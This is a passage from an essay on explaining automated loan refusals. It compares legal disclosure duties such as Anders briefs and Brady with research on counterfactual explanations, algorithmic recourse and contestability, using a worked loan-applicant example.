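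Hodgkinson (2001), in *No-Merit Briefs Undermine the Adversary Process in Criminal Appeals*, supports Souter from experience. Hodgkinson first helped an Arizona judge review appeals that lawyers had declared meritless, then spent over two years as a public defender in Kansas, where the courts expected a full brief in every appeal. Back in Arizona, Hodgkinson could find an arguable issue in almost every appeal declared meritless, including those of far more experienced lawyers. But two years of practice would make anyone better at finding issues, and Hodgkinson is a committed opponent of no-merit briefs, so this is fairly weak evidence that being on the client's side made the difference.

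Hodgkinson describes a more telling case, a Kansas appeal over cocaine possession. On a first reading, Hodgkinson saw no good issue to raise. But a brief was due anyway, and after starting to write it, Hodgkinson noticed a problem with the police search. The appeal court reversed the conviction and excluded the evidence.

### The Idaho rule

Under the Kansas approach, a lawyer can't withdraw from an appeal just because it looks hopeless. The lawyer argues it as well as possible, and the court decides it like any other appeal. Lawyers call this the Idaho rule, after the Idaho Supreme Court's decision in *State v. McKenney* (1977). The American Bar Association had proposed the idea ten years earlier, and courts in Missouri and Colorado had adopted it in 1971.

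According to Duggan and Moeller, the Idaho judges objected to Anders because they thought that a lawyer's request to withdraw prejudiced the court against the client, and that dealing with such requests took more time than hearing the appeal. Duggan and Moeller favour the Idaho rule but acknowledge a serious drawback. The court no longer searches the record itself, so nobody else is looking for the best point if the lawyer misses it.

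The rule also forces lawyers to make arguments they consider frivolous, which professional ethics normally forbids. Nevada, New Hampshire and Georgia created an exception for criminal appeals. In Oregon, the lawyer writes a two-part brief and signs only the first part, which sets out the case and the facts. The second part contains the points the client wants to raise. Weber calls the entire approach "wholly unacceptable" because it could flood the courts with bad arguments. Duggan and Moeller reply that the court has to review these issues either way.

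### How often judges disagree with the lawyer

There are few figures on how often a court finds merit after an Anders brief. Weber reports a count by Judge Roger Miner of the federal appeal court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In 1997, 82 of the 850 criminal appeals filed there came with Anders briefs, and the court let the lawyer withdraw in the "vast majority" of those 82. This suggests that judges seldom disagree with the lawyer, but it doesn't give a rate. Even an exact rate would overstate how many defendants benefit, because an arguable point can still lose.

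For comparison, 14.9% of the 2,080 first appeals against felony judgments that Heise, King and Heise (2017) studied in *State Criminal Appeals Revealed* ended in the defendant's favour. State courts resolved these appeals in 2010. Appeals that the defendant's own lawyer calls frivolous would probably succeed much less often.

Comparing states doesn't settle whether the Idaho rule helps. In New Jersey, where the public defender's office did not file Anders briefs in the mid-1990s, defendants won 12.5% of 112 sampled first appeals. In California, under the Wende procedure, they won 19.3% of 311. The states differ in too many other ways for New Jersey's lower rate to count against the Idaho rule, but the comparison isn't evidence of a large benefit either.

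The court's own search has mattered in individual cases. In *Chapman v. State*, a Florida lawyer filed an Anders brief that cited nothing from a record of more than a thousand pages. The court found at least two arguable issues, and Chapman had already raised the substance of one in a brief he wrote himself. In *State v. Kerby*, an Ohio court noticed a possible problem with a confession, appointed a new lawyer to argue it, and eventually threw out the conviction.

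### Duties to reveal facts that help the other side

An Anders brief must identify possible arguments. Other rules require only the disclosure of facts, but they apply to people working against the person those facts would help.

One of these rules covers hearings that only one party attends. Suppose a company asks a judge for an emergency order to stop a former employee from using its customer list, and the employee doesn't yet know about the case. At an ordinary hearing, the company's lawyer could present only the company's side and leave the other side to the employee's lawyer. When only the company is present, Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which states base their own rules, requires its lawyer to tell the judge all the material facts he knows that she needs to make an informed decision, including those that hurt his client, though he doesn't have to argue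 for the employee.

In an opinion on disability benefits, the North Carolina State Bar considered how far this duty extends. A lawyer had asked a client's doctor for a letter, and the doctor replied that the client was not disabled. The Bar advised that the lawyer could withhold the letter, even though nobody represents the government at these hearings, because the agency prepares its own file beforehand and the judge can investigate. Federal regulations have required claimants to submit unfavourable evidence as well since 2015, so the advice is out of date. But the Bar's test, whether the decision-maker has another way to learn the facts, is still sensible.

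In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must give the defence favourable evidence if it is material to guilt or punishment. Withholding it violates the defendant's rights even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. At his murder trial, John Brady had admitted taking part in the crime but said his companion did the killing. His lawyer had asked for the companion's statements, and the prosecution withheld one in which the companion admitted to the killing.

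The weakness of the Brady rule is that the prosecutor applies it. Under later cases, evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. The prosecutor, who already believes the defendant is guilty, therefore has to judge whether a document could have led to a different verdict or sentence. If she gets this wrong, the defence may never find out the document exists.

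Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, have a broader duty. Article 54 of the court's founding treaty requires them to investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally, so they must look for evidence that helps the accused as well as disclose it. If it is unclear whether they must disclose something, the judges decide. In 2008 the judges suspended the court's first case, against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, because the prosecutors had obtained more than 200 documents by promising confidentiality and could not show them to the defence. The case resumed after the judges gained access to the documents.

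### The devil's advocate

The Catholic Church once had an official prepare the case against making someone a saint. From 1587, this was the job of the Promoter of the Faith, popularly known as the devil's advocate. The candidate's supporters answered the objections, and the pope decided. The case against the candidate would otherwise have been missing, because the people who brought a candidate's case to Rome wanted it to succeed.

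Pope John Paul II ended the devil's advocate's adversarial role in 1983, though the office itself survived. He canonised 482 people during his papacy, compared with 98 by the other twentieth-century popes. The same reform also reduced the number of miracles required, and John Paul II was keen to create more saints, so the increase may not mean that the devil's advocate had been stopping weak candidates.

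### What carries over to an AI decider

The rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Who must speak | To whom | What they owe | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anders brief | The defendant's lawyer | The appeal court, with a copy to the defendant | Possible arguments for the appeal | The court, which examines the whole record |
| Wisconsin's version | The defendant's lawyer | The appeal court, with a copy to the defendant | Possible arguments, and why they fail | The court, which examines the whole record |
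| Wende brief | The defendant's lawyer | The appeal court, with a copy to the defendant | A summary of the case | The court, which examines the whole record |
| Idaho rule | The defendant's lawyer | The appeal court | A full argument | The court, but only on the points argued |
| Model Rule 3.3(d) | The lawyer for the party who is present | The judge | Material facts, including harmful ones | Often nobody until the absent party responds |
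| Brady | The prosecutor | The defence | Material favourable evidence | A court, if the evidence comes to light |
| International Criminal Court | The prosecutor | The defence | A search for favourable evidence, and disclosure of it | The judges |
| Devil's advocate (before 1983) | A church official | The Church authorities and the pope | Arguments against sainthood | The candidate's supporters, then the pope |

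Everyone in the table who must argue for a side either represents that side or holds an office created to argue for it. Lawyers and prosecutors on the opposing side have to disclose only facts. A lender's AI doesn't represent the applicant, so these precedents support a duty to disclose favourable facts more strongly than a duty to argue from them. If the lender told her, "Your bank statements show 72 rent payments, all on time", it would be doing roughly what the law requires of a prosecutor. None of these rules would require it to add that its formula ought to count rent. A duty to add that would need to be justified by the other arguments for a best-case statement, such as that it helps people who can't draft an appeal.

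Model Rule 3.3(d) fits best when an AI drafts a decision for a human to sign. A loan officer who reads only the draft relies on the AI to tell her what is in the file, much as the judge in an emergency hearing relies on the one lawyer present. Under the North Carolina test, the AI should report the rent payments to her even if it recommends a refusal. The duty would matter less if she read the whole file herself. Under the International Criminal Court's rule, the AI should also search the file for facts in the applicant's favour.

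Two parts of the Anders procedure also carry over to AI decisions, because neither depends on the writer's loyalty. The first is the ban on bare conclusions. A reviewer can check a list of the favourable points, with page references, against the file, but can't check a statement like "We considered everything you sent". The second is the defendant's right to see the brief and add to it. Chapman noticed arguable points that his lawyer left out. Likewise, only the loan applicant knows that she repaid the loan still on her credit file.

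The advocate's loyalty and the separate court are harder to reproduce. An organisation can instruct an AI to argue as forcefully as possible for the applicant, but the organisation chooses the AI, writes the instructions, and may prefer that the refusal stands. It could bring in someone independent, as some countries do with special advocates in secret security cases, but then the AI that made the decision would no longer be stating the applicant's case.

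An Anders brief also goes to judges who have not yet decided the appeal and who must examine the record themselves. A lender that writes the best case for an applicant and then rejects it acts as both lawyer and court. The applicant would come close to the protection Anders gained only if she could appeal to a reviewer who took no part in the refusal, can see the whole file and can reverse the decision. If the Idaho judges were right that a lawyer's doubts prejudice the court, the reviewer should read the case in her favour before the lender's reply.

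## The case for saying what would have changed the outcome

An applicant who is refused a loan usually still needs the money. If the lender tells her it would have approved her with debts at 24% of her income, she can start paying them down without having to persuade anybody. Supporters of counterfactual explanations think a usable fact like this is worth more to most people than an argument.

### Why people ask "why this and not that?"

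Part of the case comes from research on how people explain things to each other. Tim Miller, who later proposed evaluative AI, surveyed this research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and concluded that people want contrastive explanations. These explain why one outcome occurred rather than a specific alternative. *Explainable AI* (2017) describes them as answers to the question "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the person expected. People often leave the foil unstated. When the applicant asks "Why did you refuse me?", she means "rather than approve me".

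A good answer depends on the foil. Suppose her neighbour also earns €40,000 and has been in his job for three years, but his debts are only 20% of his income, so he scored 12 and got the loan. If she asks why the lender refused her and not him, the answer is debt alone, because they are identical in everything else the formula counts. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) makes the same point about birds. A beak and feathers can't explain why a bird isn't a magpie, since magpies have them too, but a lack of white plumage can. Such answers are easier to give than a full causal account because the explainer needs to know only where the two cases differ.

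The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, whom *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites as a critic of the theory, doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks traditional theories can handle the ones that are. It is also unclear how much contrastive explanations help people. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a software agent that fetches coffee. A full explanation of why it took its own staff card has six parts, while an explanation of why it took that card instead of a colleague's has two. In an experiment, Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive explanations, but no clear benefit from giving an explanation at all. Refusing someone a loan is very different from fetching coffee, but the result is a reason not to assume that people benefit from the explanations they prefer.

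"We refused you because your debts are 30% of your income and not 24%" is a contrastive explanation, while "We would have approved you if your debts had been 24%" is a counterfactual one. People often conflate the two, according to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), but the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes, as when a lender can only approve or refuse. Miller's findings therefore lend some support to counterfactuals as well.

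### The 2017 proposal

Counterfactual explanations became popular in machine learning after *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them for automated decisions. In the paper's example, a person who earns £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that the lender would have approved it if they had earned £45,000.

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better one. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining how the model works inside. Such an explanation would be hard to follow, because a large neural network can have more than ten million parameters and a person can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A lender can produce a counterfactual just by running the model on different inputs, and it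 can keep most of the model secret. They wanted organisations to offer counterfactuals to anyone who asked, including people who got the decision they wanted and people whose case a human had partly decided.

A counterfactual shows what the decider's conclusion depends on, and that may be a bad reason. Wachter and colleagues imagine someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The counterfactual "I wouldn't trust you if you had been born in June" would then be true, even though birthdays have nothing to do with honesty.

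### How the search works

Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by looking for the inputs x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x stands for the applicant's actual inputs: an income of 40, debt of 30 and 3 years in the job.
- x′ stands for a set of altered inputs.
- f(x′) is the score that the lender's model gives to the altered inputs. The model itself stays fixed.
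- y′ is the score she needs, which is 10.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between her actual inputs and the altered ones.
- λ is a positive number that sets how much a missed target counts compared with distance.

The sum is large if the altered score is far from 10 or if the altered inputs are far from her real ones. The best x′ therefore changes her inputs only slightly and brings her score to 10.

Measuring distance is awkward because the inputs are in euros, percentages and years. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's typical spread and add up the results. Their measure of spread is the median absolute deviation. For income, you take the median income in the data, work out how far each person is from it, and take the median of those distances. Suppose the spreads among this lender's applicants are €15,000 for income, 8 percentage points for debt and 1.5 years for time in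 the job. The applicant is three points short, and she could close the gap by changing any one input:

| Change | Amount needed | Typical spread | Scaled distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher income | €7,500 | €15,000 | 0.5 |
| Lower debt | 6 percentage points | 8 percentage points | 0.75 |
| Longer in the job | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 |

The income change has the smallest scaled distance, so the lender would write, "We would have approved you if you had earned €47,500." Combining changes would not shorten the distance, because a change of one spread adds 6 points for income (0.4 × 15) but only 4 for debt and 3 for time in the job.

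A computer reaches this answer by starting with a small λ and raising it. With λ at 0.1, the penalty for missing the target is small, and the best x′ has an income of about €45,400 and a score of 9.17. With λ at 1, the income is about €47,300 and the score is 9.92. With λ at 10, the score is 9.99, and the search can stop. For complicated models, Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points, because a single run can get stuck on a poor answer.

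The choice of distance greatly affects the changes the search returns. Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 30.5. Without scaling the inputs, the search returned an average of 4.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4.0, and an exam score of 31.2. When the researchers divided each input by its standard deviation, another measure of spread, the search left the grade average unchanged and returned an exam score of 33.0.

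Adding up the scaled changes without squaring them also matters. If the method squared them, the loan applicant would learn that she needed about €4,400 more income, debt of 28.4% and nearly three more months in her job. That counterfactual is correct, but most people would find "€7,500 more income" easier to use.

For two Black students in the law school data, the nearest counterfactual changed their race as well as their exam score. One student would have had an average prediction if they had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white. Nobody can follow that as advice, but it shows that the model's predictions depended on race.

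All this requires a model that the lender can run again on altered inputs. If a language model writes "you would have got the loan if…" without testing altered inputs, the statement may be only a guess.

### Whether the person has any recourse

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering actionable inputs, which are those the person can change, such as income but not age. Some inputs can change in only one direction. For example, a person can gain a PhD but not lose one. Ustun and colleagues search for the easiest change that is feasible for that person and would make the model approve them. They list the results in a flipset, where each item is a different change, or combination of changes, that would flip the decision.

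Ustun and colleagues' software can also prove that a person has no recourse, provided the model adds up weighted inputs, as the loan formula does. They tried it on data about 30,000 credit card customers, using several versions of a model with nearly the same accuracy. Some versions gave every rejected customer a way to qualify, while others gave some customers none. The cause was an input recording whether a person had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. They suggest recording only recent defaults.

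A second experiment left people under 35 out of a model's training data. The median young adult who was turned down then had to move at least one input by 66 percentiles to qualify, compared with 14 when the training data included young people. A lender could run this kind of check before it refuses anyone. The same problem would be hard to spot by reading refusal letters one at a time.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, explain why recourse matters beyond a single decision. Somebody may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to support a family. If the lender refuses and offers no way to reverse the decision, the whole plan fails. People make long plans only if they expect to be able to recover from setbacks, so knowing that recourse exists is valuable even to those who never use it. This is a strong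 argument for giving people some route to approval, but a weaker one for including one counterfactual in a letter, because the applicant can plan around the advice only if following it leads to approval.

### From a changed input to an action

The advice to earn €7,500 more may be wrong even for the simple loan formula. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Recourse* that changing one input often changes others. In their example, someone earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. Their lender requires the salary plus five times the savings to reach $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people in this position save 30% of what they earn, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to their savings, and together these are enough. The counterfactual salary would take a raise of $25,000, two and a half times as much.

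The same thing happens to the loan applicant, because her lender measures debt as a percentage of income. She owes €12,000. If her salary rises to about €44,050, that debt falls from 30% to 27.2% of her income, and her score reaches 10 (17.6 − 13.6 + 6). She therefore needs a raise of about €4,050 rather than €7,500.

How she gets the raise matters too. If she moves to a new employer for €47,500, her time in the job drops to zero and her score falls to about 6.4, lower than when she first applied. She would have done what the letter suggested and ended up further from a loan. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) uses a similar case to show that inputs don't correspond neatly to actions. The letter would have to mention that time in the job counts, even though the counterfactual doesn't change it.

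Karimi and colleagues would replace the nearest counterfactual with the set of actions that takes the least effort, taking their knock-on effects into account. To calculate those effects, a lender needs a causal model of its applicants' lives. Wachter and colleagues had anticipated this objection to counterfactuals, and replied that accurate causal models are very hard to build and that people can use a counterfactual to check their data for mistakes without one. That is a fair defence of counterfactuals as explanations, but not as advice. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien make the same distinction in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, arguing that recourse is a problem of recommendation, not explanation.

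Barocas and colleagues identify several other assumptions that counterfactual advice relies on:

- Typical spreads reflect what changes cost people. In fact, they reflect how much applicants differ from each other. Finding €2,400 once to pay down a debt may be much easier than getting a permanent raise of €7,500, although the raise is "nearer".
- The loan is the only thing at stake. An applicant may want to change jobs for better health insurance, and advice to stay put would cost her that.
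- Moving towards the target always helps. A complicated model might favour people with two to four years in a job and mark down those with five or more, so someone could overshoot.
- The only outcomes are yes and no. Lenders also set interest rates, and the change that gets someone an expensive loan may not get her a cheap one.

A lender can deal with some of these problems. For example, it can require its model never to penalise a longer time in the job, and it can state the interest rate along with the counterfactual. It is harder for the lender to account for how much a change would burden an applicant, because it doesn't know her circumstances. It could ask about her health, family and career plans, but Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, since she would have to give up her privacy to get advice that is meant to respect her autonomy.

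Deciding what counts as actionable raises the same difficulty. Ustun and colleagues' example flipset has the applicant open savings and retirement accounts, which Venkatasubramanian and Alfano note may be impossible for an undocumented immigrant. They think panels that include people affected by a system's decisions should settle which actions it may recommend.

### When things change before she applies again

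Recourse takes time, and the lender may have a new model when the applicant returns. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a student who retakes classes for a year to reach the grade cut-off for a computer science degree, but by then the university has raised it.

Wachter and colleagues suggest that an organisation could keep using the old model for people who have received a counterfactual from it, or agree by contract to approve them if they meet the counterfactual's terms by a certain date. They suggest only that organisations could make such agreements, so Barocas and colleagues overstate the suggestion when they describe them as arguing that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. A lender that made such an agreement would be taking a risk, since a recession might make last year's terms too generous, and it would probably set a short deadline.

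Keeping the old model solves only part of the problem, because people's circumstances also drift, for example with inflation or a changing job market. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) simulated this drift while holding the model fixed. Recommended actions failed more often as the drift grew stronger, even with methods designed to withstand uncertainty. The researchers propose a method that accounts for the drift, but it needs a decent forecast of how applicants' circumstances will develop.

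The loan applicant could run into this. Suppose she repays €2,400 in half a year, as the 24% figure implies, but her employer cuts her pay to €38,000. The €9,600 she still owes is 25.3% of her new income, and her score is 9.6 (15.2 − 12.6 + 7), so the lender would refuse her again under the same formula. A promise to approve her "once you have repaid €2,400" would help her, but a promise to approve her "at 24%" would not. If lenders make promises, they should tie them to things applicants control.

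### Many counterfactuals for one refusal

The applicant's refusal has far more than three counterfactuals. She would also reach 10 by earning €2,500 more and cutting her debt to 26%, or through countless other combinations. There may not be a single nearest counterfactual. If the typical spread for debt were 12 points instead of 8, the debt change would be 0.5 away, the same distance as the income change and every mixture of the two.

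A counterfactual therefore gives a change that would have been enough but may not have been necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient changes from necessary ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient ones. The applicant could easily misread "We would have approved you if you had earned €47,500" as "You need to earn €47,500", and give up because she can't. Two lenders with the same formula could also give her different advice because their other customers differ, and a lender could choose its spreads to suit itself.

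The obvious reply is to give people several counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues recommended and flipsets do systematically. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) notes that researchers have also added a term to the search that rewards counterfactuals for differing from each other. If the loan applicant is shown all three single changes, she can choose between asking for a raise, repaying €2,400 and waiting 18 months, based on which is easiest for her, something only she knows.

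But more counterfactuals reveal more of the model. For a formula that adds up three weighted inputs, the three changes in the table reveal the entire approval rule, because three points fix a plane. Anyone who knew her original inputs could work out whether the lender would approve any other applicant. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist for this reason. The objection is weaker where the law already entitles people to the weights, as it would for simple models under the Dutch regulator's draft guidance. Lenders with complicated models could show three or four varied changes while revealing much less.

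### Advice that improves only the score

A lender uses a score because it is supposed to predict repayment, but the applicant can sometimes improve her score without becoming more likely to repay. She could borrow €2,400 from her brother to pay down her bank debt. If the credit bureau doesn't know she borrowed from him, her recorded debt falls to 24% and she gets the loan, although she owes as much as before. The lender is worse off, and she may be too if she can't keep up the payments.

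Advice drawn from a model can also be silly or harmful. Ustun and colleagues print a flipset for a 28-year-old that includes making one payment 60 to 89 days late, up from none. Another applicant's flipset includes getting a telephone. The models had presumably picked up quirks in the data, and a method that only searches for ways to raise the score will pass them on as advice.

The best response is to use inputs that affect a person's ability to repay and leave the others out of the advice. Ustun and colleagues suggest testing how much easier approval becomes when people can also change inputs that are easy to manipulate, such as their social media presence. A large difference would be a reason to fix the model.

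Changing a score without changing what it is meant to measure isn't always wrong, though. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention a hiring tool that favoured applicants called Jared. An applicant who changed his name to Jared would be no better at the job, but it would be odd to blame him for getting round a rule that should never have existed. Whether the advice is a form of cheating depends on whether the decision should take that input into account, which the counterfactual doesn't show.

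### What a counterfactual concedes

If a lender tells an applicant who earns €40,000, "We would have approved you if you had earned €47,500," the explanation presupposes that the lender was right to refuse her. A counterfactual like this takes the lender's facts and rule as given and shows only which other facts would have satisfied the rule. A best-case statement is an argument that the lender should have approved her as she was.

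The best-case statement was mostly about the applicant's 72 on-time rent payments, but a counterfactual could never include them, because it is found by searching over the formula's inputs and rent isn't one of them.

If the refusal was correct, she loses nothing by this concession and will probably get more use out of the counterfactual. If the lender was wrong, she may spend a year and a half meeting a condition that it should never have imposed. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would reduce that risk by adding a sentence to the letter that tells people to appeal if they believe they already fit the profile described. This might help an applicant whose file contains a mistake, though it is disputed how well counterfactuals help people contest decisions in general. It would not help her argue that rent should count.

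## The case for giving people evidence to contest with

Suppose the lender was wrong to refuse the applicant. Its statement of reasons lists what it relied on, and its counterfactual describes what would have satisfied its formula, but neither shows that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that she needs evidence that would oblige the lender, by its own standards, to reverse the refusal.

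### What makes a refusal wrong

A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know in advance who will. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore distinguish three decisions about the same person. Let y be 1 if she would repay and 0 otherwise.

- The normatively correct decision fits what would really happen: approve if y = 1.
- The epistemically correct decision is the right one given a limited set of facts x, here her income, debt and years in the job: approve if p(x) > τ. The true share of people with those facts who repay is p(x), and τ is the lender's risk threshold, the chance of repayment that it requires.
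- The actual decision is the one the lender makes: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ. Its model's estimate is p̂, and x̃ is what its file says about her, which may be wrong.

Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment and its model estimates an applicant's chance at 84%. If 93% of people with her income, debt and time in the job repay, the refusal was epistemically incorrect. If the true figure is 84%, the refusal was epistemically correct, although she would probably have repaid. A lender that requires 90% accepts turning away many people who would have repaid.

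Freiesleben and colleagues hold the lender to its own goal and threshold, and leave aside objections such as an applicant's complaint that 90% is too strict. Most disputes over automated decisions never reach a court, so the applicant usually has to persuade the lender.

### Why explanations reveal only an error nearby

Many researchers hope that explanations will help people spot bad decisions, because the reasons given will contradict common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this on data about 1,000 German borrowers, using a decision tree, a model that sorts people with a series of simple questions. The tree rejected an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This looks absurd because asking for a larger loan shouldn't make someone a safer borrower.

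The clash shows that something is wrong, but the tree's mistake could be the approval at 1,382. In an artificial example, a lender approves people whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%. It refuses someone whose true chance is 20% and whose estimate is 40%, but lends to a very similar person whose true chance is 26% and whose estimate is 52%. Common sense is right that the two should get the same decision, but the lender should have refused them both, because their true chances are below 50%.

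Freiesleben and colleagues offer similar proofs for two other popular methods. LIME runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a person's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights show which way each input pushes the decision. Anchors looks for a short set of conditions, such as "debt above 28% and under four years in the job", under which similar people would almost always get the same decision. If LIME's weights indicate that a larger loan request improves someone's chances, the model's estimates are probably wrong for some cases close to that person's, but the error may not have changed any decision.

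The proof for Anchors is less convincing. Suppose a loan officer knows that people with good savings always deserve approval, and Anchors shows that the model refuses anyone who wants a long loan. If a refused applicant has good savings, the model was wrong about her, not just about a similar applicant. The proof's counterexample avoids this only because the person in it doesn't meet the rule. Still, Anchors adds little here, because the officer's rule alone was enough to show the mistake.

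The German example is also extreme. The researchers picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, and the tree was right about 68% of people, when approving everyone would have been right about 70%. But the logical point applies to better models too, because most models make errors somewhere, and finding one nearby is weak evidence about a particular refusal.

The evidence someone needs depends on their complaint. The Finnish man who learned that he would have got a loan as a woman needed no further evidence about whether he would repay. He objected to the lender considering his sex at all, and a counterfactual proved that it had.

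### A wrong value in the file

The simplest evidence for reversing a decision is a mistake in the person's data, such as a repaid loan that is still on the applicant's credit file. If the loan was for €3,200, her true debt is 22% of her income and her score is 16 − 11 + 6 = 11, so the lender should have approved her. The lender could deny that only by arguing that its own formula gives the wrong answer.

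Some mistakes don't change the decision. If her true debt were 28%, her score would be 8 and the lender would still refuse her. She therefore needs to see the values the lender used and find out what score the model would give with the corrected ones. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "what-if" access, and they would limit it to a few relevant inputs.

### Rival models

Building a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start its training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender could have used this rule, with the same cut-off of 10:

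score = 0.5 × income − 0.4 × debt + 1 × years in job

The other formula is right about past customers exactly as often as the lender's own. Under it, the applicant scores 20 − 12 + 3 = 11 and would get the loan. But someone who earns €25,000, has debts at 20% of income and has spent five years in the job would be refused, scoring 9.5 instead of 10. If the lender has no reason to prefer its own formula, it is hard to justify using that formula to refuse the applicant.

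One rival model that approves an applicant proves little, because with enough attempts anyone could find a formula that approves her. Freiesleben and colleagues would have the lender draw rival models at random from the process that produced its own, without looking at her data. Suppose it draws 100, of which 30 approve her and 70 refuse. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models got her case wrong. In general, if her data are correct, the chance that a randomly drawn model decides wrongly about her is at least the smaller of the two shares.

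The disagreement shows that this way of building models is unreliable for her, but not that her refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. If she should have been refused, the 30 approving models were wrong and the lender's model was right. The disagreement is a good reason to look at her case again, but Freiesleben and colleagues go too far when they list it among the kinds of evidence that warrant a reversal.

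### Overruling evidence

A refusal that is right on the facts the formula uses can turn out to be wrong once somebody adds another fact. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence. In their example, a professor accuses a student of cheating and the student produces drafts, handwritten notes and a version history.

The applicant's 72 on-time rent payments would likewise be grounds for overturning the refusal if people with her income, debt, time in the job and rent record repay more than 90% of the time. The argument rests on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

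The lender has no model that includes rent, so nobody can calculate her new chance of repaying. She has to persuade someone that her record is worth enough points, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect a negotiation. Of the three kinds of evidence, this one most needs an argument to go with it.

They also try to prove that deciding on more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. The proof works for a threshold of 50% but not for stricter ones. Suppose a formula gives each of 100 applicants a 91% chance of repaying. A lender that requires 90% approves them all and is wrong about 9. Rent records then show that 50 of them have a 97% chance and the other 50 have an 85% chance. The lender now refuses the second group and makes about 44 wrong decisions, mostly by refusing people who would have repaid. It is still better off, because it avoids most of the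 defaults.

This is a reason to consider extra evidence when a refused person sends it, and to be more careful about collecting it from everyone. Someone the lender has already refused can't lose the loan by sending her rent records.

### Huang and Grote's case for letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote require less of the evidence. Contestation concerns a decision already made, and they think information supports it if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. Overturning the decision may require more. By the standard for triggering a review, disagreement among rival models is good evidence, and a strange counterfactual sometimes is too.

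They still find that counterfactuals miss many kinds of error. In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. A counterfactual about the ratio would alert her to the error, but one about her savings would not. The bank can't know which to send because it doesn't know about the mistake. Showing Aisha her record is easier and far more reliable.

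In another example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with that condition tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual "you would have been at lower risk if you were not vegan" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the usual pattern doesn't apply to him.

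In a real case, employers turned down Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. To contest this, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered the result but did not affect his work, which he could support with reports from earlier jobs. The same counterfactual would have been less useful to an applicant with the same result but no such reports.

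Discrimination can also depend on a combination of traits. A hiring model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking every combination of ten yes-or-no traits would take 1,023 counterfactuals.

Huang and Grote would therefore let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Behm could ask about the personality test, and the loan applicant could enter a debt of 22%. They would limit the number because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. The limit protects a complicated model better than a simple one like the loan formula, which a few answers would reveal.

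Queries, like counterfactuals, can't take account of the applicant's rent payments. She needs a person who can receive evidence of those payments and act on it.

### Stewart's 168 cases

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithms used in hiring, credit, housing, health care, criminal justice, public benefits and online platforms. Among the cases that had ended, the side challenging the algorithm succeeded in 101 of 109 where it had obtained evidence about the system, and in 1 of 11 where it had not. The one success without such evidence concerned a mass lockout from California unemployment benefits, which the state reversed after a public outcry.

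The quality of the organisation's explanation seemed to make no difference. Challengers with evidence succeeded over 90% of the time whether the explanation was detailed, vague or missing. Four challengers received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

Stewart doesn't claim that access caused the success, since lawyers seldom take cases they can't prove. Stewart also coded all the cases alone, which is another reason for caution. Challengers counted as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects how strong their case was. Three of the losses without access were by Uber and Lyft drivers whose arbitration agreements kept them out of court, so they might have lost even with evidence.

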